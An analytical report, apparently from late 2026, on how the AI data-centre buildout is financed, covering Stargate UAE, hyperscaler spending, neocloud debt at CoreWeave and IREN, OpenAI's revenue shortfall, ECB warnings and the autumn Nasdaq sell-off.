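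Stargate UAE is an obvious target. It is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, and Iran's armed forces named Stargate in a video in April. In October a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned that AI facilities across the region could be targets if the fighting resumed.

Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters in September that the UAE was redesigning the campus. The first phase would go ahead with extra protection, but the rest would probably become a network of smaller sites, some of them underground, with air defences and backup power. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

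Spreading the chips across several sites would make it harder for one attack to destroy them all, and would let customers keep copies of their data elsewhere in the country. It would also cost more, because every site needs its own grid connection and cooling. Large training runs work best when the chips are close together, so the same number of chips might do less useful work.

### Whether tighter rules would delay the campus or help it

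Past deliveries support the view that American controls will slow the campus. The first batch arrived six months after Washington approved it. The current exemption lasts nine months, and investors have to plan further ahead than that. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argued in May that the uncertainty was the bigger problem, because indecision delays investment.

Chiara Spina, who teaches entrepreneurship at the business school Insead, told The National that greater scrutiny could work in the UAE's favour if its data centres proved extremely safe. The November rule partly supports her argument, because a company choosing between Malaysia and Abu Dhabi now has a reason to prefer Abu Dhabi, where G42 can import chips without a licence. But Abu Dhabi has this advantage only over other foreign locations, and could lose it in April.

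Even if G42's exemption lapsed, chips could probably keep arriving for some American companies because their approval has no end date. How much this would help Stargate UAE depends on whether BIS counts G42, which is building it, as a recipient. If it does not, the campus could fill with chips for OpenAI and Oracle while local users such as Mubadala had too few. The rules may affect who can use the compute in Abu Dhabi more than whether the campus is built. The war and the pace of construction seem more likely than the rules to delay the first phase.

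### What Abu Dhabi gives up

In 2024, G42 gave up its Huawei equipment and its stake in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Going without Chinese chips probably means little loss of performance in training large models, since no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips at that. But Chinese chips might be good enough for running finished models, which is much of what a regional exporter of AI services would do.

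By forgoing Chinese chips, Abu Dhabi mainly gives up a fallback. If Washington refused to extend the exemption, a country with a Chinese supplier could buy more from it, and could use that option as leverage in negotiations beforehand. Keeping a small Chinese supply as insurance is hardly possible, because BIS considers an applicant's record, and a few Huawei servers could put the much larger American supply at risk. Al Otaiba said in May, "We are not hedging," and on AI chips Al Mubarak was broadly right that a country has to choose between the US and China.

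Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, argues that a country without its own compute must rent it and depend on someone else (Khaleej Times' *'Build it and they will come'* (2026)). Owning American chips removes only part of that dependence, because since November BIS has had a say in which customers may use them, even after they are installed.

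## How to test whether capital is available on acceptable terms

Al Mubarak said that access to capital was acceptable. A better test of this than Mubadala's own experience is whether the companies that build data centres can raise money, and on what terms. Mubadala is a poor test because it mostly supplies capital and receives tens of billions of dollars a year from earlier investments.

Whether a company can raise money at all is a separate question from how much it pays for it. A company that finds lenders or investors may still pay more than its project can earn back, in interest, shares sold cheaply or claims on its equipment. In November 2026 nearly every large AI company could still raise money, but some were paying far more for it than others.

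### What the largest spenders plan

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend about $730 billion between them in 2026. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), a German comparison of AI infrastructure shares, takes these figures from company guidance in October and November:

| Company | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $200 billion |
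| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $140 billion |
| Oracle | $92.5 billion (year to May 2027) |
| SpaceX | $85.6 billion |
| CoreWeave | $38 billion |
| Nebius | $27 billion |

LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) gives slightly higher figures for Microsoft and Meta, which would bring the total for the four companies to about $745 billion. SpaceX's spending is rising sharply. It spent $48.1 billion in the first nine months and expects to spend another $35 billion to $40 billion in the last three.

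The plans for 2027 are larger but less firm. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that the company will spend considerably more than this year. Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026) reports that in August analysts expected the major data-centre operators to spend more than $1 trillion, including $301 billion from Alphabet. Bank of America's estimate for the hyperscalers goes up to $1,163 billion. Analysts have raised their 2027 forecasts for the five largest spenders by an average of 183%, compared with a usual revision of 33%. Because their forecasts have lagged so far behind rising spending, they could be just as slow to reflect a cut.

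None of these companies has announced a clear cut. In July Amazon raised its 2026 plan from $200 billion to $220 billion, Alphabet raised its own, and Meta raised the bottom of its range, as NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns* reports. It is unclear whether Microsoft has cut its plan. Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026) put Microsoft's 2026 plan at $190 billion in April, and the October figure is about $20 billion lower. Microsoft said in July that its forecast was unchanged apart from an accounting change, which may explain the gap. Even if Microsoft did cut its planned spending by that much, the industry's total spending would still be far above its 2025 level.

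### Six sources of money, from the sturdiest to the most fragile

Operating cash is the money a business generates after paying its running costs. A company that builds with it doesn't depend on lenders, so this source should last longest in a downturn. But it no longer covers all capital expenditure at Amazon or Meta. Amazon invested $77.3 billion in the third quarter, and its free cash flow (operating cash minus capital expenditure) over the past twelve months was minus $42.4 billion. In the same quarter, Meta's capital expenditure exceeded its operating cash flow for the first time.

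Bank of America's 2027 estimate includes a cash shortfall of about $163 billion for the hyperscalers. If that is the gap between capital expenditure and operating cash, operating cash would still cover about 86% of the spending. The hyperscalers could therefore keep building on a very large scale without outside money, though less than they plan. They would also need cash for dividends and maturing debt.

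The hyperscalers fill the gap mainly with bonds. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds, the category for safer borrowers, in the first nine months of 2026. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), wrote to two members of the European Parliament that investors in the euro area had absorbed the new bonds smoothly, but that issuing so many had raised the companies' borrowing costs in both dollars and euros (Lagarde, 2026). The hyperscalers' bonds also pay a growing premium over those of other companies with the same credit rating, especially at long maturities. The ECB thinks this may mean that investors find the ratings too generous, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*.

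Oracle has the least room to borrow more. According to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026), S&P Global cut Oracle's credit rating in June to one notch above junk, the category for riskier borrowers. Many funds are not allowed to hold junk bonds, so one more downgrade could force some of them to sell their Oracle bonds. LaC News24 reports that Goldman Sachs expects big tech companies to borrow another $400 billion in 2027, at interest rates of about 11%. That rate is almost certainly wrong, because CoreWeave, a much weaker borrower, has issued bonds that pay 9.75%.

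A convertible bond lets its holder exchange it for shares at a set price. Investors accept lower interest for the chance of a gain, so convertibles suit companies whose shares people expect to rise. CoreWeave raised about $4.2 billion this way in the third quarter. Convertibles work less well after the share price falls, which is when a neocloud is likely to need the money most.

Money from share sales is the safest kind for a company because the company never has to repay it. But the market for new shares can close within days. Anthropic's listing in November was the largest ever. The Wall Street Journal put the proceeds at $81 billion, while dpa-AFX's *'WSJ': OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht* gives about $107 billion, a difference too large to be rounding. ECB staff expect American listings to raise about $212 billion in 2026, up from $44 billion in 2025, so companies have become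 used to a source of money that was much smaller a year ago.

OpenAI's current funding round shows how a company can still have access to capital while the terms get worse. The company had wanted $30 billion or more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. It is now seeking $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*. Few companies have ever raised that much privately, so capital is hardly scarce, but investors are setting limits they were not setting earlier in the year.

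Private credit consists of loans from investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market. Aldasoro and colleagues expected its role to grow quickly as the AI boom outgrew companies' operating cash. Lenders often rely on a contract with a hyperscaler. A developer gets a company such as Microsoft to promise years of rent, then borrows against that promise to build the data centre. Repayment then depends on the tenant and the lease. CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan facility, which it closed in the third quarter, supports shorter customer contracts, so lenders will depend sooner on CoreWeave finding new customers for the same chips. CoreWeave did not name the lenders in its results, so it is unclear how much of the loan came from private funds.

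Neoclouds are the most exposed to expensive debt. CoreWeave (2026) reported a third-quarter loss of $709 million, with net interest expense of $846 million, about four times its operating income of $207 million. Its debt had reached about $46.9 billion, according to International Business Times Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026), and it expects to pay $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion in interest in the fourth quarter. Over the first nine months of the year, its operating income was only $14 million on revenue of $8.3 billion, according to dpa-AFX's *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026).

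Lenders accept this partly because they look at adjusted earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, which for CoreWeave were $2.26 billion, or 2.7 times its interest. That measure leaves out the falling value of its chips, so it shows that CoreWeave can pay its lenders now, but not that it can afford to replace the chips when they are obsolete.

Investors in CoreWeave's bonds were much less comfortable. Shortly before the results came out on 10 November, its 2031 bonds yielded more than 15%, according to Freedom Bunker's *CoreWeave Pops On Beat And Raise* (2026). Insuring $10 million of its debt against default cost more than $1.1 million a year. If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, a common assumption, that price implies about an 18% chance of default each year. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of insurance want a profit for taking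 the risk. Freedom Bunker republished these prices from a market blog, so they are less reliable than the company's accounts.

But the company's own behaviour supports them. Its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, ruled out further unsecured borrowing by the parent company through 2027 at current yields, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). So a company with $132.5 billion of contracted revenue finds the price of unsecured borrowing unacceptable, though it can still borrow against its customers' contracts. This counts against Al Mubarak's claim for neoclouds.

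IREN, a former bitcoin miner that now rents out AI chips, is earlier in the same process. In the three months to September it lost $263 million on revenue of $228 million. *IREN-Aktie springt zweistellig hoch* (2026) reports that IREN's debt net of cash rose from $216 million to about $4.4 billion in that quarter. The company plans to invest $15 billion by the end of June 2027 and has $9 billion of that covered. The remaining $6 billion depends on market conditions, according to wallstreet-online's *IREN verliert 17 Prozent* (2026).

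Press accounts of these results need checking. *IREN legte die Bilanz zum abgelaufenen Quartal vor* (2026) gives IREN's loss as 6 cents a share, but Kollmann gives 66 cents in *IREN Stock Pops After Q1 AI Cloud Revenue Nearly Triples*. The 6-cent figure is clearly a slip, because a $263 million loss would then imply more than 4 billion shares, rather than the about 400 million implied by 66 cents.

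Both companies increasingly get money from their customers in advance. CoreWeave expects about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits in the three months after its results. One of IREN's customers, an AI research company, will pay 90% of the cost of the chips up front, according to *IREN Aktie* (2026). Prepayment is good evidence of demand, but it moves the need for capital to the customer. If the customer is an AI company that depends on its investors' money, this transfers the risk without reducing it.

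### Circular financing

Circular financing comes last because a supplier that stops investing in a customer can end both the customer's funding and its own sales to that customer. Suppose a chipmaker invests $2 billion in a neocloud. Because that money would absorb losses first, lenders agree to provide another $6 billion, and the neocloud spends all $8 billion on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $8 billion of sales, a quarter of which is its own money. If it then stops investing to save $2 billion, the lenders may withdraw too, and it would lose all $8 billion of sales.

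CoreWeave's funding plan for 2027 appears partly circular. Intrator told analysts that prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia should cover most of the company's spending that year, Gulf News reports, but he did not say how much would come from each. Money from Nvidia is circular if it pays for Nvidia's chips, whereas a prepayment from a bank that wants compute is ordinary business. If CoreWeave borrows less in the bond market because of the price, it may have to rely more on suppliers.

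IREN has a milder version. It installs Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia is also one of its customers. The arrangement may be sound, because Nvidia needs compute for its own research, but in a slump IREN could lose a customer just as its equipment lost value.

Circular links also affect profits at much larger companies. Hyperscalers own stakes in AI developers and count increases in the value of those stakes as profit. Alphabet reported a second-quarter profit of $112.1 billion, almost four times that of a year earlier, according to The Daily Upside. Seven large technology companies, including Alphabet, together earned about $142 billion in the third quarter, so much of Alphabet's second-quarter profit was probably an unrealised gain. Alphabet cannot use such gains to pay for a data centre until it sells the shares or borrows against them.

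### What $10 billion of chips must earn

A buyer of chips has to recover their price, plus interest or a return to investors, before they stop earning. The annuity formula gives the equal yearly payment that does this:

P·r/(1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here P is the purchase price, r is the yearly interest rate and n is the number of years the chips earn money. For $10 billion of chips at 6% over five years, the payment is 10 × 0.06/(1 − 1.06^−5), or about $2.37 billion a year. Customers have to pay this much plus the cost of power and staff.

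| Case | Needed each year | Increase over the first case |
|---|---|---|
| 6% interest, five years | $2.37 billion | |
| 9% interest, five years | $2.57 billion | 8% |
| 6% interest, chips start six months late | $2.68 billion | 13% |
| 15% interest, five years | $2.98 billion | 26% |
| 6% interest, three years | $3.74 billion | 58% |

A six-month delay raises the debt to about $10.3 billion through added interest, and leaves only four and a half years of the chips' five-year life in which to repay the debt. This costs more than raising the interest rate from 6% to 9%, though a short chip life costs far more than either. At the 15% yield on CoreWeave's bonds, however, interest costs about twice as much as the delay. Construction delays and newer chips should be the main concerns for a hyperscaler that borrows cheaply, but a neocloud also has to worry about borrowing costs.

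IREN has already had such a delay. It had aimed to have contracts worth more than $4 billion a year running by the end of 2026, but now expects to reach this in January or perhaps at the end of February, because Microsoft requested a design change and suppliers were late. Contracts worth about $1 billion a year were running in September, so each month of delay postpones roughly $250 million of revenue, more than IREN took in during the whole third quarter.

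Chip life is the hardest of these numbers to know. The ECB warns that much of the debt runs longer than the chips' useful economic life. If a company borrowed $10 billion over five years at 6% and its chips became worthless after three, it would still owe about $4.35 billion. Current rents suggest a longer life. CoreWeave says rents for its Hopper chips and its Ampere chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, rose 30% to 50% in a quarter. But old chips are valuable now because new ones are scarce, so a glut could quickly shorten their useful life.

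Whether rents cover these payments depends a good deal on when a company signed its contracts. Fink's estimate for a data centre is equivalent to $50 million to $75 million per megawatt. If chips account for $30 million of that, the chips must earn about $7.1 million a year per megawatt in the first case in the table and $11.2 million in the last. CoreWeave's revenue was running at about $9.2 million per megawatt, according to Jim Chanos, an investor who bets on falling share prices, while IREN's new contract with the AI research company brings in about $22 million.

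The two companies may count megawatts differently, and CoreWeave's older chips cost less than this example assumes, but the gap is still large. CoreWeave seems to be earning older, lower prices on many of its contracts, which would help explain why Chanos puts its pre-tax return on capital at only 2% to 3%. Some of that capital is also tied up in sites that are not yet running. At $22 million, a new project could remain viable even if its chips lasted only three years. The buildout therefore looks profitable at November 2026 prices, as long as customers can keep paying them.

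### Whether AI companies can pay

OpenAI has promised to buy about $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade. On 3 December the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was falling behind its fourth-quarter revenue targets (*OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, 2026, carried in full by Hindustan Times). Its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook. People familiar with the matter attributed the shortfall mostly to the weak reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2.

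Reuters could not immediately verify the report, but its starting figure is public. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in November that annualised revenue was close to $50 billion at the end of September. Annualised revenue makes a growing company look larger, because it projects recent sales over a full year. According to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*, OpenAI's actual third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, equivalent to $40 billion a year.

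If OpenAI has four years to pay the $750 billion and its revenue starts from $50 billion, revenue would have to grow by about 60% a year for total sales over that period to match the commitments, with nothing left for staff or other costs. If it also spent the more than $130 billion it had on its balance sheet in September, it would need growth of about 50% a year. OpenAI has grown faster than that before, and its revenue rose by about half in the third quarter. But two flat months make the calculation look much worse, and a company that misses its targets will find it harder to raise the difference from investors.

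Two months is a short time, though. OpenAI's sales surged after it released GPT-6 in September, so growth may come in jumps that follow good models. Its advertising business, which started earlier this year, has also reached $3 billion in annualised revenue. Some of the missing customers may have gone to Anthropic, which now has higher revenue and much smaller losses. Customers who switch AI companies still pay for compute, so OpenAI's trouble is weaker evidence about the industry than about OpenAI.

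The hyperscalers' sales give a broader check. Amazon's quarterly cloud revenue grew 39% in a year to $46 billion, and quarterly revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, grew 48% to $33.2 billion. Together they added about $95 billion in annualized revenue. The two companies plan to spend $390 billion in 2026. If all of it went on chips, they would need about $93 billion a year under the five-year calculation at 6%.

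Those numbers are close partly by luck. The comparison makes the spending look easier to cover than it is, because cloud revenue also has to cover running costs. But buildings last much longer than five years, some of Amazon's spending is on its shops and warehouses, and most of the equipment bought in 2026 had not yet earned a full year's revenue. The comparison at least suggests that the spending is not wildly out of proportion to sales.

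Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, argues that demand will cover the cost. She says the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic, both customers of the hyperscalers, shows that people are willing to pay for AI. According to Mint, she considers the risk of the data centres now under construction close to the ordinary risk of investing in shares. Order books support her argument. Amazon's cloud backlog has more than doubled to $578 billion, and Jassy expects growth above 40% in both 2027 and 2028. CoreWeave raised its prices by 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter, and still had buyers waiting.

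The weak point in this argument is that AI companies pay for much of their compute with investors' money. A hyperscaler's backlog includes these companies' commitments to buy compute, and OpenAI cannot meet its commitments from its current sales. The backlog is therefore not independent evidence that OpenAI will be able to pay. John Turner, the historian who studied railway investors with Gareth Campbell, adds that investors can lose money on a building boom even when it benefits society.

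### Musk's cash shortage and the comparison with subprime lending

Five days after Al Mubarak called access to capital acceptable, Elon Musk wrote that "the cash shortage is also going to be nuts next year". According to Mint, he reasoned that companies pay for compute before it earns anything, so if the industry takes a few months longer to get it working, it needs hundreds of billions of dollars more to cover the delay. Musk asked where that money would come from.

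The arithmetic behind Musk's warning is plausible, because if companies spend $1.2 trillion in 2027, three months of spending comes to $300 billion. But a delay creates a new shortage only if companies have not planned for it, so the warning depends mostly on whether delays get longer. If companies spent $800 billion in 2026 and already waited three months for revenue, they had $200 billion tied up. Keeping the same delay in 2027 would require only $100 billion more, while doubling it to six months would require $400 billion more.

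Musk knows the problem firsthand because his company SpaceX is among the largest spenders. SpaceX also leases out computing capacity, so it could gain if rivals ran short of cash and built less. He and Al Mubarak can both be right, since Al Mubarak was describing November 2026 and Musk was predicting 2027.

On 16 November, the day of Al Mubarak's interview, the ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, warned that AI financing was shifting from shares to debt and could compete with governments for capital (Realtid's *ECB varnar*). Two days later the ECB published *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga, 2026), which compares the rapid move into debt with the dotcom bubble and with subprime lending, the American mortgages to risky borrowers that led to the 2008 financial crisis.

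The comparison rests largely on debts that are hard to see. When a hyperscaler signs a lease on an unfinished data centre, American accounting rules keep the lease off its balance sheet until the building is ready to use. Meanwhile, the developer can borrow against the promised rent. Infobae's *El BCE ve "paralelismos" entre el auge del endeudamiento de la IA* (2026) reports an ECB estimate that large technology companies had more than $4 trillion of such commitments in the second quarter, far more than the liabilities on their balance sheets. Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt* puts the total at $4.5 trillion for eight companies, almost four times the 2025 figure. The Federal Reserve counts more than $3 trillion for seven of them.

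These totals include orders for chips and computing time that companies will receive in return for their money, so they are not all debt in the usual sense. They probably also count some spending twice. If Anthropic commits to renting compute from Google, and Google orders chips to provide it, the totals include both commitments. But a company whose sales disappoint will still have to honour its commitments or pay to get out of them.

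AI lending resembles subprime lending in its opacity, but subprime borrowers were households with little income to spare, whereas Amazon and Microsoft have very profitable businesses outside AI. According to the Catalan newspaper Ara, the ECB pointed out in June that private credit funds, unlike subprime lenders, carry little debt and raise most of their money for long periods, so they are less exposed to a panic. American private credit is about as large in dollars as the subprime market was in 2006, but only about half as large relative to the economy.

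Losses would probably start among the hyperscalers' suppliers. The Bank for International Settlements warned in June that if hyperscalers cut their spending, data-centre developers, engineering firms and other suppliers could struggle to repay what they had borrowed to expand (Axios, *The AI boom's historical warning*, 2026). The ECB thinks that borrowing on this scale could lead to overcapacity and credit losses even if AI transforms the economy. Neither warning contradicts Al Mubarak on access to capital, since both institutions assume that lenders are still lending, perhaps too freely.

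The neoclouds will provide the earliest evidence of whether that continues. CoreWeave's $9 billion of prepayments should arrive by about 10 February 2027, and IREN has until the end of June to raise the $6 billion it still needs. If IREN raised the money at a rate well below the 15% on CoreWeave's bonds, neoclouds would also be starting to get capital on acceptable terms. If it had to cut its plans despite $20.3 billion of signed orders, the shortage of capital would be holding back projects that already have customers.

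## What markets and the economy did before and after the remark

Technology shares had been falling for almost six weeks when Al Mubarak spoke. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of nearly all the companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, set a record on 6 October 2026. It had lost 8.9% by its last close before the day of the interview, and it fell another 2.5% that day. His audience could already see that AI shares were falling, so only later events can count for or against his forecast.

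| Date (2026) | Event | Nasdaq Composite, close | Below record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Record | 27,600 | |
| 2 November | Eve of the US midterm elections | 25,164 | 8.8% |
| 5 November | Largest one-day fall in 19 months | 24,315 | 11.9% |
| 9 November | Rebound as oil prices fall | 25,251 | 8.5% |
| 13 November | Day after Huang resigns from Nvidia | 25,136 | 8.9% |
| 16 November | Al Mubarak speaks | 24,510 | 11.2% |
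| 19 November | Anthropic's shares start trading | 23,879 | 13.5% |
| 20 November | Lowest close of the sell-off | 22,618 | 18.1% |
| 23 November | Nvidia reinstates Huang | 24,090 | 12.7% |
| 25 November | President Trump announces new tariffs | 23,586 | 14.5% |
| 1 December | Recovery | 24,800 | 10.1% |
| 4 December | Renewed fall | 24,187 | 12.4% |

Most of these closes come from daily Associated Press summaries, such as La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 10/6/2026* (2026). The closes for 13, 19, 20 and 25 November were calculated from the next session's change.

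### From the October record to the remark

The decline began in October, when companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $2.5 trillion in value. Results from Alphabet and Meta had failed to reassure investors that AI spending would pay off, according to CNA's *Nasdaq set to confirm correction as AI spending worries mount*. The index then fell 5.52% on 5 November, two days after the Democrats won control of Congress, and closed in a correction for the first time since its record high.

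A week later, on 12 November, Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive and left the board, and that its finance chief, Colette Kress, would serve as interim chief executive. Huang had admitted to an affair, and there were allegations that the woman was a Chinese spy, which he has said he does not believe. Nvidia's shares fell 12% to 14% at the open but were down only about 4% by midday, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026).

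Huang's departure was a main topic at the Semafor conference where Al Mubarak spoke. Amazon's Andy Jassy said there that he expected no effect on Amazon, according to Head Topics' *What tech CEOs are saying about the saga around Jensen Huang’s exit* (2026). La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 11/16/2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia led the market down again that day. American exchanges close at 1 p.m. California time, so Al Mubarak may have known how far the market had fallen by the close when he answered.

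### The week of the remark and after

Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, well above expectations, but its shares fell 22.9% that week, their worst week since October 2008. They fell 14% on Friday 20 November alone, after Reuters reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was looking into the company's accounting. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.28% that day, losing the last of its gains for the year. CNN's *Wall Street sell-off wipes out Nasdaq’s gains for the year* puts the total loss in market value since 6 October at about $8.7 trillion.

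Anthropic went public during the sell-off, selling its shares at $83. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November, closed at $97.17 that day and closed at $88.91 the next. On 25 November they traded just under $75, and The Irish Times reports that the company's value dipped below $1 trillion. That figure is hard to reconcile with the prospectus, which implies roughly 18 billion shares, worth about $1.35 trillion at $75. By 1 December the price had recovered to $110.76, above the first day's close, so MGX probably still had a paper gain after the worst of the sell-off.

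The Composite rose 6.5% on 23 November, when Nvidia brought Huang back. Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway, because futures prices pointed to a higher opening before Nvidia's announcement, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 11/23/2026* (2026). The index was falling again by 25 November, recovered until the start of December, and then dropped 2.4% on 4 December after the report that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets.

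The index fell 7.7% from its close on 16 November to that Friday, but by 4 December it was only 1.3% below the 16 November close. Most of the decline from the record therefore came before or on the day of the remark.

### Whether either index closed in a bear market

The Composite did not fall 20% from its record, which would have taken it to 22,080. Its lowest close was 538 points above that level.

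The Nasdaq 100, which tracks the exchange's 100 largest non-financial companies, came much closer to a bear market. Its record close was 31,224.47, also on 6 October, according to *Handel in New York* (2026), so a bear market required a close of about 24,980 or lower. On 20 November it fell as low as 24,910 during the day but closed at 25,028.98, according to *Schwacher Handel* (2026). That was 49 points, or 0.2%, above the threshold.

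The index fell below the line again during trading on 25 November before closing at about 26,047. The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026) gives two lows for that day, 24,910 and 24,970. The first is the same as the low of 20 November, so it is probably a mix-up, but both are below the line.

Reports that the Nasdaq "entered a bear market" usually refer to these brief dips. They can also come from measuring against the Nasdaq 100's intraday peak of 31,361 on 6 October. The index's close on 20 November was 20.2% below that peak. The usual convention compares only closing prices, and by that standard neither index had entered a bear market by 4 December.

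On 4 December the Nasdaq 100 closed at 26,895.39, according to *Schwacher Wochentag in New York* (2026). That was 13.9% below its record, while the Nasdaq Composite was 12.4% below its own. The Composite would have had to fall another 8.7% to reach the threshold for a mild reset in share prices, or 31.5%, to about 16,560, for a severe one.

If the index does reach the mild line, Al Mubarak will deserve less credit than the 20% figure suggests, because at the last close before the day he spoke, the index was only a further 12% fall away from it. Corrections are also common. This was the Composite's sixth in four years, according to finanzen.at's *The Nasdaq Just Had Its 6th Correction in 4 Years* (2026).

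### Why prices fell

Analysts blamed doubts about AI spending, interest rates, Nvidia's leadership, the midterm elections and tariffs. The kinds of shares that fell help to separate these explanations:

| Index | What it covers | 6 October to 20 November | 6 October to 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | Nasdaq-listed companies, heavy in technology | −18.1% | −12.4% |
| S&P 500 | Large American companies | −11.6% | −6.7% |
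| Dow Jones Industrial Average | 30 large American companies | −6.5% | −1.5% |
| Russell 2000 | Smaller American companies | −8.8% | −2.0% |

Everything fell at first, but by early December the remaining losses were mostly in technology. This pattern fits an explanation specific to AI better than a general one.

Tariffs are the least likely explanation for the fall. Trump announced the new ones on 25 November, after the Composite's lowest close, and the Nasdaq 100 recovered most of that day's losses before trading ended.

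The midterms explain more, but mainly the fall on 5 November. That day the data-centre companies IREN and Applied Digital fell more than 14% and the turbine maker GE Vernova 7.5%, while Amazon and Alphabet lost only 2.2% each, according to The Straits Times' *Nasdaq posts biggest daily drop in 19 months* (2026). This pattern fits investor fears of local limits on data centres, since a hyperscaler that builds less also spends less, while its suppliers lose orders. But technology shares had risen on 4 November, when investors already knew a good deal about the results, and by 9 November the Composite had regained about two-thirds of its loss on the 5th. The elections also cannot explain October's decline, because the Nasdaq 100 was in a correction by 2 November, the day before the vote, according to The Indian Express' *Wall Street slumps as AI stocks tumble, Nasdaq nears correction*.

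Nvidia is so large that its troubles clearly moved prices, but Huang's absence was probably not the main cause of the sell-off. The Composite closed only 0.5% lower on 13 November than on 9 November, although he had resigned in between, and two days after his return it was lower than on the day he came back. Derek Halpenny of the bank MUFG called the return "a sideshow to the real issue", by which he meant higher interest rates and the strain they put on AI financing.

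The simple interest-rate explanation doesn't fit the dates. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was 5.28% on the day of the stock market's record, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Climb To Record Highs As Treasury Yields Ease* (2026). It was lower during the sell-off, at 4.92% on 20 November and 4.82% on 25 November, partly because frightened investors were buying bonds. Shares in smaller companies, which usually suffer most from expensive credit, had also recovered nearly all their losses by 4 December.

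Halpenny's version is harder to dismiss because it concerns AI borrowers in particular. These companies pay the government's rate plus a risk premium, which can rise even while government yields fall. Short-term rates were also heading up. By 1 December traders saw a nearly 90% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise its rate the following week, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). Shares of CoreWeave, whose borrowing costs were already very high, fell 57%, from $91.72 on 6 October to $39.51 on 20 November.

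Doubts about the returns on AI spending explain more of the falls than any other cause, since they were present in October, before the elections and Huang's resignation, and again on 4 December. Nvidia lost about 8% that day, even though more companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell and government bond yields dropped, which should have helped technology shares if interest rates were the main problem. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) connects the fall to doubts, worsened by the OpenAI report, about whether AI can earn enough to justify the investment. The day's trading is fairly good evidence for this explanation, but the hostile questions Huang had faced from senators the day before may also have contributed to the fall.

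Investors also sold shares for nearly the opposite reason, the fear that AI agents will replace expensive software licences. Head Topics' *Bärenmarkt droht* links this fear to the falls of 17 November, when shares in the software company Salesforce lost 9.5% and those of 57 of 62 other large software companies also fell. An investor could reasonably have both worries, because AI could be useful enough to ruin software companies and still earn too little for the companies that build data centres.

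Some share prices implied that investors did not expect current profits to last. On 20 November Micron, the memory maker, traded at about four times its expected 2027 profit. At that price a buyer would earn back the investment in about four years if profits held steady, so investors must have expected a steep drop. Nvidia's shares were cheaper relative to forecast profits than at any time since 2002. These ratios can't show who was right, because they depend on the analysts' forecasts that investors doubted.

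### Whether the fall was a mild cold

David Kelly, a strategist at JPMorgan Asset Management, gave the most optimistic reading on the worst day. He told CNN that the sell-off looked like "a mild cold" and should be over in a week or two. Unlike Al Mubarak, he gave a deadline, which fell on 4 December. He was roughly right about the broad market, as the S&P 500 was by then 5.6% above its close on 20 November and less than 10% below its record. But he was too optimistic about technology, because the Composite was still more than 10% below its record and AI shares had just had another very bad day.

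Jack Hidary, who founded the AI company SandboxAQ, told The National in Abu Dhabi on 23 November, hours before Huang's return, that this was "a healthy correction". He blamed nerves, rising interest rates and investors adjusting their holdings before the end of the year. His test was whether anything fundamental in the economy had changed from one day to the next, and he thought nothing had. The test is flawed because British railway shares would have passed it in 1845, two years before construction peaked. Hidary expected some neoclouds to run into tighter financing, and investors seem to have agreed, judging by CoreWeave's share price.

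Arun Sundaram of the research firm CFRA called the sell-off "a meltdown" but said the fundamentals did not really justify it, so his view of AI companies was closer to Kelly's than that word suggests. Others saw deeper problems. Wei Li of BNP Paribas Securities advised against buying after the fall because the economic risks were too high, and Halpenny doubted that the financing behind the AI buildout could last.

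If Halpenny is right, companies should find it harder to raise money and should start cancelling projects. There was little sign of this by early December. On 1 December Amazon was seeking $13 billion from convertible bonds, and the data-centre company Hut 8 announced a $7.2 billion lease with an AI developer, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). But companies prepare such deals for weeks, so both may reflect conditions before the sell-off. Amazon's ability to raise money is also weak evidence that a neocloud could.

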